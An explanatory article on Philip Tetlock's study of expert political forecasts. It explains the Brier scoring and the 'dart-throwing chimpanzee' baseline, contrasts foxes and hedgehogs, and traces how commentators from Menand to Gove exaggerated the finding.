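# Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimpanzee": what his study of expert forecasts found and how the finding is exaggerated

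## The study behind the line and what the chimpanzee stands for

The "dart-throwing chimpanzee" usually stands for the claim that specialists in politics and economics forecast events no better than a chimpanzee would by throwing darts at a list of possible outcomes. The evidence comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about two decades of expert forecasts. Many readers met a harsher version of the comparison, from the critic Louis Menand, who called professional students of world affairs "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys" in his *New Yorker* review of the book. The World Bank's blog post about the book, *(Not) predicting the future*, opens with Menand's verdict.

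No chimpanzee took part in the study, as Tetlock takes great pains to admit, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which treats the phrase as a flashier way of saying "random". Tetlock compared the experts' scores with the score a forecaster earns by giving every listed outcome the same probability. The average expert did slightly better than that.

The joke is older than the study. In *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973), the economist Burton Malkiel wrote that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts at the financial pages could pick a portfolio as good as one chosen by professionals. His reason was that share prices already reflect most of what professionals know, so their knowledge gives them little advantage. That reasoning doesn't apply to elections or wars, so the joke needed separate evidence once it was about politics. Tetlock helped bring the joke into politics. In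 *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he concedes that he had used the "old" chimp metaphor himself and could hardly complain when others repeated it, although he later tired of what they made of it.

### How Tetlock ran the study

The journalist David Epstein traces the project to a committee on which Tetlock, then 30, was the most junior member. In *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), Epstein writes that Tetlock listened to renowned specialists on the Soviet Union contradict one another and refuse to yield to counterarguments. Nobody was tracking how accurate such experts were, so Tetlock decided to do it. He dates the research from 1984 to 2004. Speaking at Edge (2015), he recalled starting with very small forecasting tournaments at Berkeley in the late 1980s. He also recalled a lunch there at which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that the average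 political expert would struggle to forecast better than an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

The 284 experts who took part were volunteers, and Tetlock kept them anonymous. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe them as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of Tetlock's book, adds that he recruited them from universities, government and think tanks. They averaged more than twelve years of experience in their specialties, and most had a doctorate.

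The fullest short account of what Tetlock asked the experts is in Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and the notes published with it by the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Tetlock called the experts dilettantes when they forecast outside their field. Comparing the two sets of forecasts shows what specialist knowledge adds to general knowledge, so it tests something close to Kahneman's remark. The countries came from a pool of about sixty across nine regions of the world, and each expert answered an average of about seventeen questions per country.

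Most of the questions concerned political leadership, economic performance and policy, or defence. Experts forecast, for example, whether the largest party in a legislature would lose that position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it. They also forecast whether growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next two years, and whether defence spending would take a larger share of the budget. Tetlock added special exercises on events of the day, including a possible war in the Persian Gulf in the early 1990s and a possible bubble in American technology shares.

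Most questions offered three possible outcomes: more of something, less of it, or about the same. Tetlock set numerical boundaries between them where he could. In David Van Nuys's interview *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts* (2005), he gave the example of a government whose debt stands at 35% of national output. The expert had to judge whether the debt would stay within five percentage points of that figure, rise above that range or fall below it. Tetlock wanted answers that anyone could later look up in a political encyclopedia, so that no liberal or conservative could dispute the scoring. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book. A rating of 7 therefore means a 70% probability.

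Tetlock's main questions asked for forecasts one, three or five years ahead, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which revisits the same data. He also asked for some forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead, but when his 2005 book went to press, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year ones had come due. The scores in the book are therefore almost entirely for forecasts of five years or less.

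Sources give two very different totals for the study. Gardner and Tetlock give "some 28,000 predictions", and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, gives about 29,000. Epstein gives 82,361 but calls them "probability estimates", which very probably explains the gap. An expert who answers a three-outcome question supplies three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. Some questions had only two possible answers, so the division need not be exact. If this is right, each expert answered a little under a hundred questions, and writers who report 82,361 "predictions" are counting most judgments three times.

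The experts knew that Tetlock would check their answers, which Muehlhauser considers a substantial incentive to answer carefully, but they also knew that nobody would see their names beside their scores. Collins suspects that they answered many questions off the top of their heads, since people are unlikely to build a model for every question in a long survey. The study measured the quick judgment of informed people working alone, which is different from the months of analysis a government might commission.

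### The chimp baseline and the scores

Tetlock could compare forecasts with random guessing because each question came with a list of possible answers. The answers did not overlap and covered every possible outcome, so a blind guess had a one in three chance of being right with three options and a one in two chance on a yes-or-no question. The chimp baseline is the score earned by assigning those equal probabilities to the options.

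The chimp baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins reports, pointed out that the questions were hard and the answers on offer were all sensible. No option allowed anyone to forecast growth of a million per cent, for example. Whoever wrote the questions had already excluded absurd outcomes and chosen reasonable ranges, and the chimp benefits from that knowledge. Experts would presumably beat it by much more if the questions were easier or if they had to supply their own answers. A narrow win over the chimp therefore shows only how much the experts could add once they had been given the plausible outcomes.

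Tetlock judged the forecasts on two qualities. The first is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Tetlock's calibration score is based on the squared gaps between probability and frequency, so a score of 0.01 corresponds to an average gap of about 10 percentage points and 0.04 to about 20. Lower scores are better.

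The second quality is discrimination, which is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A higher discrimination score is better. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a weather forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

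On three-option questions, the chimp baseline assigns a 33% probability to each option. Exactly one of the three comes true, so the baseline is perfectly calibrated, but it has zero discrimination. An expert can beat it only by telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones well enough to outweigh any calibration errors.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts both qualities into one number. For each outcome, take the gap between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Square the gaps and add them up:

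Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

Here each p is a stated probability and each o is the 1 or 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, full certainty in something that does not happen, scores 2. Some researchers score only one side of a yes-or-no question, which halves the score. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, a report on surveys of political scientists, does this, so it gives the dart-throwing chimp a score of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that the formula above gives when applied to both answers.

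The baseline spreads probability evenly across the options, as a great many darts would, so the image of a single dart is slightly misleading. An animal that threw one dart and gave a 100% probability to the option it hit would score 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.33. Spreading the probability evenly scores half that.

### How a knowledgeable expert can lose to the chimp

An invented example shows what this scoring does to a confident forecaster. None of the figures in it come from Tetlock's data.

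On a question with three possible outcomes, the chimp baseline puts a third on each and scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667 whichever one happens. An expert might instead put 80% on a favourite and 10% on each of the others. If the favourite happens, the expert gets an excellent score of 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. If one of the others happens, the expert scores 0.8² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.46, more than twice as bad as the chimp's score.

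Suppose also that the outcome this expert rates most likely happens half the time. That shows real knowledge, because random picks would be right only a third of the time. Yet the expert's average score is 0.76, halfway between 0.06 and 1.46, and the chimp's score is better. To match the chimp, the expert's top picks would have to be right about 57% of the time.

A second expert with the same favourites and the same record of success, who claims only 50% for each favourite and 25% for each alternative, comes out ahead:

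| Forecast | Score if the favourite happens | Score if it does not | Average when right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp baseline (a third each) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Confident expert (80/10/10) | 0.06 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| Modest expert (50/25/25) | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The two experts know the same amount about the world and differ only in how much they claim to know. Their scores can be broken down into the two qualities described above, discrimination and calibration. Both experts are right half the time, when chance would give a third, and this discrimination lowers their scores by 0.042, from the chimp's 0.667 to 0.625. The modest expert has no calibration penalty, so 0.625 is that expert's final score. The confident expert said 80% where the truth was 50%, and 10% where it was 25%. This adds a calibration penalty of 0.135, about three times the improvement from discrimination,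 and brings the total to 0.76.

A score near the chimp's, or below it, can therefore come from overconfidence as well as ignorance, and the Brier score alone is not enough to tell which. An expert who knew nothing and said "a third each" would tie with the chimp, and so would a well-informed one who was right 57% of the time and claimed 80%. The overconfident expert could improve at once by making every probability less extreme, while the ignorant one would have to learn more about the subject. The distinction matters for reading Tetlock's results because he told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the book's major finding was serious overconfidence among political experts.

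## What the study found about experts

Tetlock compared the experts with several other forecasters besides the chimp. From least to most accurate, they finished in roughly this order:

| Forecaster | Result |
|---|---|
| Berkeley undergraduates | Far less accurate than the chimp baseline |
| Chimp baseline | The same probability for every outcome |
| Experts and dilettantes | Slightly more accurate than the chimp, and almost level with each other |
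| Simple extrapolation rules | Slightly more accurate than the average expert |
| Formal statistical models | Far more accurate than everyone else |

The undergraduates were psychology majors. Caplan, in his Bet On It blog post *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, says the comparison with these students is the book's only major one between experts and laypeople. Ignorance alone would have given the students the same score as the chimp, so they must have committed to answers that turned out wrong.

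The comparison between experts and dilettantes is stricter because the same people made forecasts both inside and outside their specialty, so differences in intelligence, schooling or temperament could not affect the result. Only specialist knowledge changed, and it hardly improved accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock call this the "diminishing marginal predictive returns of knowledge". They think more knowledge adds little accuracy beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good news outlet such as *The Economist*.

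That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. The dilettantes in this study typically had doctorates and long professional experience in politics or economics. The result suggests that a specialist on Latin America could forecast Polish politics about as well as a specialist on Poland. It is weaker evidence about newspaper readers in general, and the only laypeople Tetlock tested did very badly.

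### Why simple rules beat the average expert

An extrapolation rule forecasts that the recent past, or the usual frequency, will continue. Suppose the largest party in a legislature keeps its position at 60% of elections, strengthens it at 20% and loses it at 20%. A rule that gave those three probabilities every time would average 0.56 on the Brier score, where lower is better, compared with the chimp's 0.667. It would do this without using any facts about the country. To beat 0.56, an expert has to know which elections will be the exceptions.

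Tetlock and colleagues write that experts had trouble beating extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Gardner and Tetlock place the average expert slightly below simple forecasting rules. LeCompte writes that the average forecaster beat or tied some of them, in a chapter-by-chapter review for investors that shares the title of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock used several rules of varying quality, so both accounts may be right.

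The experts did poorly partly because they gave too little probability to things staying as they were. LeCompte reports that they made this mistake more when forecasting inside their own field than outside it. Tetlock's explanation is that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can tell a story that leads to it, and pay too little attention to how often such outcomes occur. Someone who has studied a government for twenty years can think of more ways it might fall than an outsider can, but most governments do not fall in a given year.

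The formal models did much better than any of the people. Collins identifies them as generalised autoregressive distributed lag models. These models use historical data to estimate how a quantity such as economic growth depends on its own earlier values and those of related quantities, then project the pattern forward. LeCompte quotes Tetlock as saying that the human forecasters were "distressingly closer to the chimp than to the formal statistical models".

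### How accuracy fell with time

The experts did best on questions about the following year. At three to five years, their accuracy came close to the chimp's. Tetlock told Edge that on five-year questions it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimp, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation. The average expert's "slight" advantage over the chimp therefore combines a clearer advantage on short-range questions with almost none on long-range ones. According to Tetlock and colleagues, accuracy also fell faster for some regions, periods and kinds of event than for others.

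Some decline was unavoidable, since present knowledge is less useful for predicting more distant events. But the chimp's score does not change with distance, and forecasters who recognise how little they can know need not fall below it. As the horizon lengthens, they move each probability towards the event's usual frequency and end up level with the extrapolation rule. Experts who did worse than that rule on long-range questions were still claiming knowledge they no longer had.

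### Foxes and hedgehogs

The average masks a large difference between two kinds of expert, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed a line of Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one favoured theory to every subject and are confident in the results, while foxes draw on many partial ideas and hold them tentatively.

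Tetlock used a questionnaire about how the experts reasoned to place them on a scale from hedgehog to fox. Gardner and Tetlock note that when explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and to call things certain or impossible, while foxes more often said "however" and "maybe". The two groups overlapped, and most people think in both ways to some degree.

Random guessing, the "chimp", beat the hedgehogs "rather soundly", in Gardner and Tetlock's words. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rules too, though not by much. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) are harsher in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, saying that neither group beat simple rules. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

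Collins reports that the foxes were ahead on discrimination as well as calibration. Caution alone does not improve discrimination, so it cannot fully explain their lead.

Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts inside their own field. LeCompte suggests two possible reasons. A rigid theory becomes less accurate the further ahead its holder projects it, and extra knowledge may make a hedgehog's thinking less flexible. The second reason fits the finding that hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did. A hedgehog who knows a country well has more facts to support a dramatic forecast and is less inclined to look for facts against it.

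The public was also more likely to hear from these experts. LeCompte reports a positive correlation between forecasters' overconfidence and their prominence in the media. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock describes an inverse relationship between his indicators of good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits. Producers may choose confident guests, and experts may become more confident after years of being asked for their opinions, but the correlation does not establish which came first. Either way, people who judge experts by those on television are relying on an unusually overconfident sample.

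### How the two groups reacted to their mistakes

Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds when events went against them. He compared their changes in belief with those required by Bayes' theorem, a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount the theorem required, and foxes by 59%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs changed theirs by 80% of the required amount, and foxes by 60%.

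To see what these percentages mean, imagine an expert who is 80% sure of a theory about some country. If the theory is right, a reform there has an 80% chance of surviving, and if a rival theory is right, it has a 20% chance. Bayes' theorem then gives the first row of this table, and LeCompte's percentages give the other two:

| | Confidence if the reform fails | Confidence if the reform survives |
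|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian revision | 50% | 94% |
| Fox | 62% | 88% |
| Hedgehog | 74% | 91% |

Foxes changed their minds too little in both cases, but they treated good and bad news alike. Hedgehogs accepted most of the good news and very little of the bad. If this expert gets one such forecast right and the next one wrong, the two results should cancel out and return confidence to 80%. At LeCompte's rates, a fox would finish at about 75% and a hedgehog at about 88%. Over many forecasts, a hedgehog who was right only half the time would become steadily surer of the theory.

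Experts explained failed forecasts in many ways without giving up the theories behind them. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. These excuses are sometimes sound. But hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did, and LeCompte notes that they were unwilling to accept the same excuses from their rivals.

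When the finance professor John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book, or a 2010 symposium on it, had already covered each of his arguments. One argument is that hedgehogs make bold forecasts and deserve extra credit when these come true. Tetlock tried giving them that credit, and LeCompte reports that no reasonable amount made up for the bold forecasts that failed. Tetlock also adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and gave partial credit for near misses, but the gap closed only when that partial credit was implausibly generous.

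Tschoegl and Armstrong make a better case for hedgehogs by considering how people use forecasts. While working in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, Tschoegl saw that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. An optimistic and a pessimistic hedgehog help to mark out that range. Hedgehogs' errors also tend to cancel out, since the average of their forecasts differed little from the average of the foxes'. This is a reason to consult several hedgehogs, but not to rely on just one.

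Open-mindedness also had a drawback. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they judged each one more likely, and the effect was stronger for foxes than for hedgehogs. Some foxes gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The limited evidence LeCompte describes suggests that the exercise made their forecasts worse.

### Whether low scores mean that experts know little

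These scores do not show that political experts know almost nothing, partly because overconfidence makes the scores worse. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's later book, about 27% of the events that experts called sure things did not happen, and about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did. Someone who claims certainty on yes-or-no questions and is right 73% of the time averages 0.54, which is worse than the chimp's 0.5.

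Caplan objected to the choice of questions. In a 2005 Econlib post, he pointed to the book's methodological appendix, where Tetlock says that a question had to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took "dumb" to mean dumb to a typical specialist. If so, Tetlock left out many questions on which experts agree and are probably right, and kept the ones on which they disagree. Caplan later said that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. "Too easy for chimps" refers to his point about the ready-made answer options.

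The mix of questions can change the result a great deal. If experts averaged 0.62 on contested questions with three options, they would narrowly beat the chimp's 0.667, since lower scores are better. Suppose the test also included an equal number of questions like whether Switzerland's territory will grow, shrink or stay the same over the next year. The experts would score almost zero on these, so their overall average would fall to about 0.31, while the chimp's would stay at 0.667. Their lead would be much larger even though they were no better at forecasting.

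This example also shows a weakness in the objection, because an extrapolation rule would get the Swiss question right too, as would most laypeople. Collins accepts that Tetlock was hard on the experts but considers the extrapolation rule a fairer standard than the chimp, and the experts still did poorly against it. Tetlock and colleagues warn that questions nobody could answer guarantee that experts fail, while very easy ones let almost anyone look skilled. As an example of an easy judgment, they write that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons.

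Caplan's argument is stronger where specialists agree with one another but the public disagrees with them. He studies such cases in economics, where he thinks the experts are usually right. Experts could show knowledge that laypeople lack on such questions, but Tetlock's scores are not enough to determine how well they would do. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Robin Hanson called it a fine hypothesis and said he hoped someone would test it.

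The political scientist Paul Quirk made a similar argument in the 2010 symposium in *Critical Review*. He held that Tetlock's methods severely underestimate the value of expert opinion, because experts have relevant information and advice on many public policy issues. He mainly blamed politicians, who he said seize on the most extreme expert views and overlook what most experts agree on. Tetlock's scores don't cover much of the advice experts give. He asked them what would happen, but an adviser usually has to judge what would happen under one policy rather than another. Such advice is much harder to score because nobody can observe the result of a policy the government did not choose.

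Tetlock responded to the symposium in the same issue with an essay, "Second Thoughts about Expert Political Judgment". In their more recent article, he and his colleagues still compare the experts unfavorably with dilettantes and extrapolation rules. They also write that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

In *Judging Judgment*, another contributor, Bueno de Mesquita (2010), accepted the low scores and found them unsurprising. He argued that experts know an unusual number of facts about a subject but are not trained to turn facts into forecasts. He also thought that Tetlock had chosen people for their knowledge of particular places and had neglected those who knew theory and method. To forecast human rights in China, for example, one could ask a specialist on China or someone who studies why governments in general tighten and loosen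 their control. Bueno de Mesquita builds forecasting models based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, so he has an interest in favoring the second kind of expert. However, the success of the formal models in Tetlock's own study gives his view some support.

Practice with feedback may matter as much as method. Graefe argues in *Predicting elections* that experts can make useful forecasts when they know a situation well and regularly find out how accurate they were. Elections meet both conditions. Weather forecasters get feedback even more often, and Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best-calibrated professionals studied. A specialist who forecasts the fate of a foreign government five years ahead gets very little feedback.

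None of these objections refutes the finding that experts are overconfident. Caplan, who raised one of them, agrees that experts make overconfident predictions about controversial questions and says they have to stop. Hard questions can explain why experts beat the chimp by so little, but not why the hedgehogs lost to it, since they would have tied by giving every outcome the same probability.

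## How "little better than chance" became "no better than chimps"

On many questions in Tetlock's study, the average expert scored only slightly better than the chimp baseline, which supports a limited version of the chimp joke. People use the joke to make at least five different claims, often stronger than this one, and the evidence in his 2005 book supports some of them much better than others.

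| Claim | Standing in the 2005 study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The average expert barely beat chance on many questions | Supported | The average lead was small and almost disappeared at three to five years |
| No expert beats chance | Unsupported | The foxes beat it |
| Experts know no more than laypeople | Unsupported | Specialists tied with other professionals, and the only laypeople did far worse |
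| Forecasting beyond five years is futile | Untested | Almost all the scored forecasts covered five years or less |
| Governments and voters can ignore expert advice | Untested | Tetlock scored forecasts, not advice |

Tetlock and Gardner compare the retelling to the game of telephone, in which a whispered phrase changes as it passes from child to child.

### How the press strengthened the finding

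The exaggeration began as soon as the book appeared. Menand's 2005 *New Yorker* review called experts "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys", although the average expert had narrowly beaten the chimp. The description is true of the hedgehogs, and of all the experts on calibration alone, because the chimp is perfectly calibrated. But it leaves out discrimination, on which the experts beat the chimp.

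Others turned the result into advice. Marginal Revolution's *Don’t trust expert predictions* (2005) has a sweeping title, but its caveat is narrower and says readers should assume experts are usually wrong in their novel predictions. In March 2006 the Journal of Accountancy told its readers that the forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than monkeys' darts. It added that the more specialised forecasters were, the less likely they were to be right. Tetlock had found something like that among hedgehogs making long-range forecasts in their own field, but specialists as a whole did about as well as dilettantes.

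Kahneman lent his authority to the harsher version in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He wrote, in words very close to Menand's, that people who study a topic for a living "produce poorer predictions than dart-throwing monkeys" (quoted in a New Atlantis essay on Brexit).

The same year, the science writer Jonah Lehrer wrote in his introduction to a *Wired* interview with Tetlock that the experts chose the right answer "less than 33 percent of the time". That would be worse than chance on a question with three options. But the experts gave each outcome a probability rather than choosing one answer, and Tetlock later told Knowledge at Wharton that being right or wrong on a probability scale is a matter of degree.

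Lehrer's figure is also hard to reconcile with the scores. For a question with three options, multiplying out the Brier formula gives:

Brier score = 1 + S − 2t

Here t is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, and S is the sum of the squares of the three stated probabilities. S is smallest, at one third, when the three probabilities are equal. To average better than the chimp's 0.667, a forecaster must therefore give the outcomes that happen an average probability of more than a third. An expert who always gives the favourite the same probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two can beat the chimp only if the favourite happens more than a third of the time.

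The experts' accuracy on their confident forecasts was well above Lehrer's figure. Tetlock (2012), in *How to Win at Forecasting*, said that when analysts were 80 or 90% confident, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. That is serious overconfidence, but random guessing would be right much less often.

### From experts' opinions to political science

In 2012 the House of Representatives voted to end National Science Foundation grants for political science. The political scientist Jacqueline Stevens sympathised with the politicians behind the vote and explained why in the *New York Times* that June. *Political Science... Ain't* (2012), a blog post, reprints much of the essay. Stevens described Tetlock's main finding fairly, writing that chimps throwing darts "would have done almost as well as the experts", but exaggerated in concluding that "research aimed at political prediction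 is doomed to fail", at least if the aim was to beat a dart-throwing chimp. Stevens proposed distributing grants by lottery among people with a doctorate in political science and a defensible budget.

The newspaper's own summary went further than the essay by dropping the word "almost." *Political Scientists Are Lousy Forecasters* (2012), a blog post that borrows the essay's title, quotes the summary as "Academics aren't better than chimps at predicting our political future."

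The Monkey Cage's *Dart-Throwing Chimps and Op-Eds* (2012) replied within a day, pointing out that Tetlock had tested the private hunches of experts, most of whom were not academic political scientists, rather than political science research. It also gave an example of research outperforming opinion, in which a simple statistical model correctly predicted 75% of Supreme Court decisions and law professors 59%. The formal models in Tetlock's study also outperformed the experts. His book is therefore poor evidence for Stevens's view that the government should stop favouring statistical research.

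The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had just joined Tetlock's team for a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence agencies, also objected. In *Who needs experts to forecast international politics?* (2012), he called it "simply wrong" to think that Tetlock regards experts as know-nothings. He mentioned early evidence from the tournament that experts revised their forecasts faster than educated members of the public when events changed. That evidence came from a small number of questions, so it justified further investigation but was not a rebuttal.

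### Brexit and the dismissal of expert advice

In Britain, politicians used the book against experts' advice on policy. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum, said the country had had enough of experts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that Gove had cited his findings as a reason to doubt that the experts knew what they were talking about. Gove criticised experts again in *The Times* on 21 October 2016, in an article headed "Experts Like Carney Must Curb Their Arrogance". Mark Carney was then governor of the Bank of England. Tetlock and colleagues cite this article and Stevens's essay as examples of reviewers exaggerating the experts' failures.

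In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock called Gove's use of the book "a somewhat dangerous misreading". The comedian John Cleese had used it in the same way. Tetlock objected to ignoring the experts completely, but he did not claim that they would turn out to be right about Brexit.

A poor score is a reason to ignore experts only if someone else would do better. In Tetlock's study, extrapolation rules and statistical models did better, but a rule that projects the recent past forward is little help with a decision that has almost no precedent. The study also gave no reason to prefer confident politicians to experts. Politicians who judge Brexit by one big idea resemble the hedgehogs, the experts with the worst record.

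*Putting political experts to the test* made an academic version of the argument in 2010. According to its abstract, the experts' failure to predict simple things such as economic growth strongly suggests that rule by experts is "worse than putting dart-throwing chimps in charge of public policy". The abstract also includes the caveat that Tetlock did not try to judge forecasts of what policies would do. This weakens the conclusion, because someone can know what affects an outcome without being able to predict it. For example, a doctor may be unable to say which smokers will develop lung cancer and still be right to advise all of them to stop.

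In February 2020, Dominic Cummings, who had run the official campaign to leave the European Union and was by then chief adviser to the prime minister, cited a different book by Tetlock. Reporters had asked him about hiring a self-described superforecaster who had made controversial remarks about eugenics. The New Statesman reports that he told them to read Tetlock on superforecasters "instead of political pundits who don't know what they're talking about". Tetlock had found a link between media prominence and overconfidence, which gave Cummings some support for distrusting pundits, but poor forecasting doesn't prove ignorance. Tetlock replied that pundits also tell stories, make moral judgments, frame issues and draw lessons from history.

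He also told the magazine that understanding and accurate prediction don't always go together. For centuries astronomers predicted the positions of the stars well while explaining them in religious terms that now seem absurd. Geophysicists today understand how the earth's plates move but often fail to predict earthquakes. Even so, Tetlock expects better explanations to lead to better predictions in the long run.

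### Tetlock's own part in spreading the line

Tetlock corrected these exaggerations for years, but some of his own summaries encouraged them. In their 2011 essay, Gardner and Tetlock warned that cynics sometimes used the results to justify "populist know-nothingism". They also wrote that the predictive value of doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes was "disconcertingly close to zero". The study could not establish this, because most of its participants had doctorates.

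In September 2012 Tetlock and Horowitz wrote in *Foreign Policy* that most experts forecasting five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps", and invited readers to imagine forecasting over fifteen or twenty years (quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, 2012). This implied that forecasts that far ahead would be hopeless, which Tetlock had not tested. That December he told Edge that analysts find it very hard to do appreciably better than chance beyond "about one year". His account in *Superforecasting* three years later was less harsh. It says that accuracy approached the chimp's level at three to five years.

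In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock says he didn't mind the joke at first, because it drew attention to his research and he thought pundits who sold untested forecasts deserved some mockery. He also repeats the loose version of it, writing that the average expert was "roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee". He tired of the joke when people began to conclude that all expert forecasts were useless, or that experts knew no more than chimpanzees. He replied that experts had done little better than guessing on many of his questions, but not all.

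By 2017 he was blaming the press more directly. The New Statesman quotes his preface to that year's edition of *Expert Political Judgment*, in which he wrote that the media had misread the book as claiming that "experts know nothing", and that people he called "know-nothings" had then taken this as proof that knowledge itself was useless. In their 2023 article, he and his colleagues wrote that the book had not shown that experts were no better than chimps, or that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile. They said the book had no direct evidence on the second point.

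### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Kahneman supported the belief that long-range forecasting is futile. Introducing Tetlock's 2012 talk at Edge, he wrote that the book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be "to a good approximation, impossible". Other research could not settle whether this was true. When Muehlhauser reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises in 2019, he found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to score.

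Tetlock had better material in the long-range forecasts he had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. Both groups had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in secession, civil war or border disputes. The other forecasters on each topic served as well-educated generalists.

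Tetlock and colleagues call nuclear status and borders "slow-motion variables" because they rarely change, and chose them to give forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Two of these countries appeared in both rounds, so the three accounted for five of the 42 proliferation questions. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

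*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured discrimination by the "area under the curve", or AUC. Suppose a government acts whenever a forecast reaches some threshold. A low threshold catches more of the countries that will go nuclear but also causes more false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, the specialists' five-year forecasts would have caught 82% of the real cases, with false alarms for 4% of the others. Plotting the share of real cases caught against the share of other cases that cause false alarms, for every threshold, produces a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it.

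The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear is higher than a randomly chosen one about a country that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
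| Border changes, specialists and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Everyone did much better than guessing, even at 25 years. The proliferation specialists lost almost no accuracy, and their lead over the generalists grew. On questions about borders, both groups became less accurate and specialist knowledge gave no advantage.

Guessing is an easy standard to beat when events are rare, though, because anyone who always forecasts "no change" will usually be right. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with two simple rules, using the version of the Brier score that scores a 50% forecast as 0.25. One rule always predicted no change, and the other always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

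| Brier score at 25 years (lower is better) | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| True frequency every time | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change every time | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The proliferation specialists' error was half that of the better rule. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third smaller than that rule's at five years but only about an eighth smaller at 25 years. Long-range forecasting was clearly possible on proliferation but close to its useful limit on borders.

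### Why specialists had an edge on only one subject

Daniel Treisman was one of three political scientists who wrote commentaries on the results. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise his explanation, expertise helps most when events follow causes that are regular but not obvious. Generalists also see obvious patterns, and expertise can't help where there is no pattern. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many different local reasons for a specialist to do the same.

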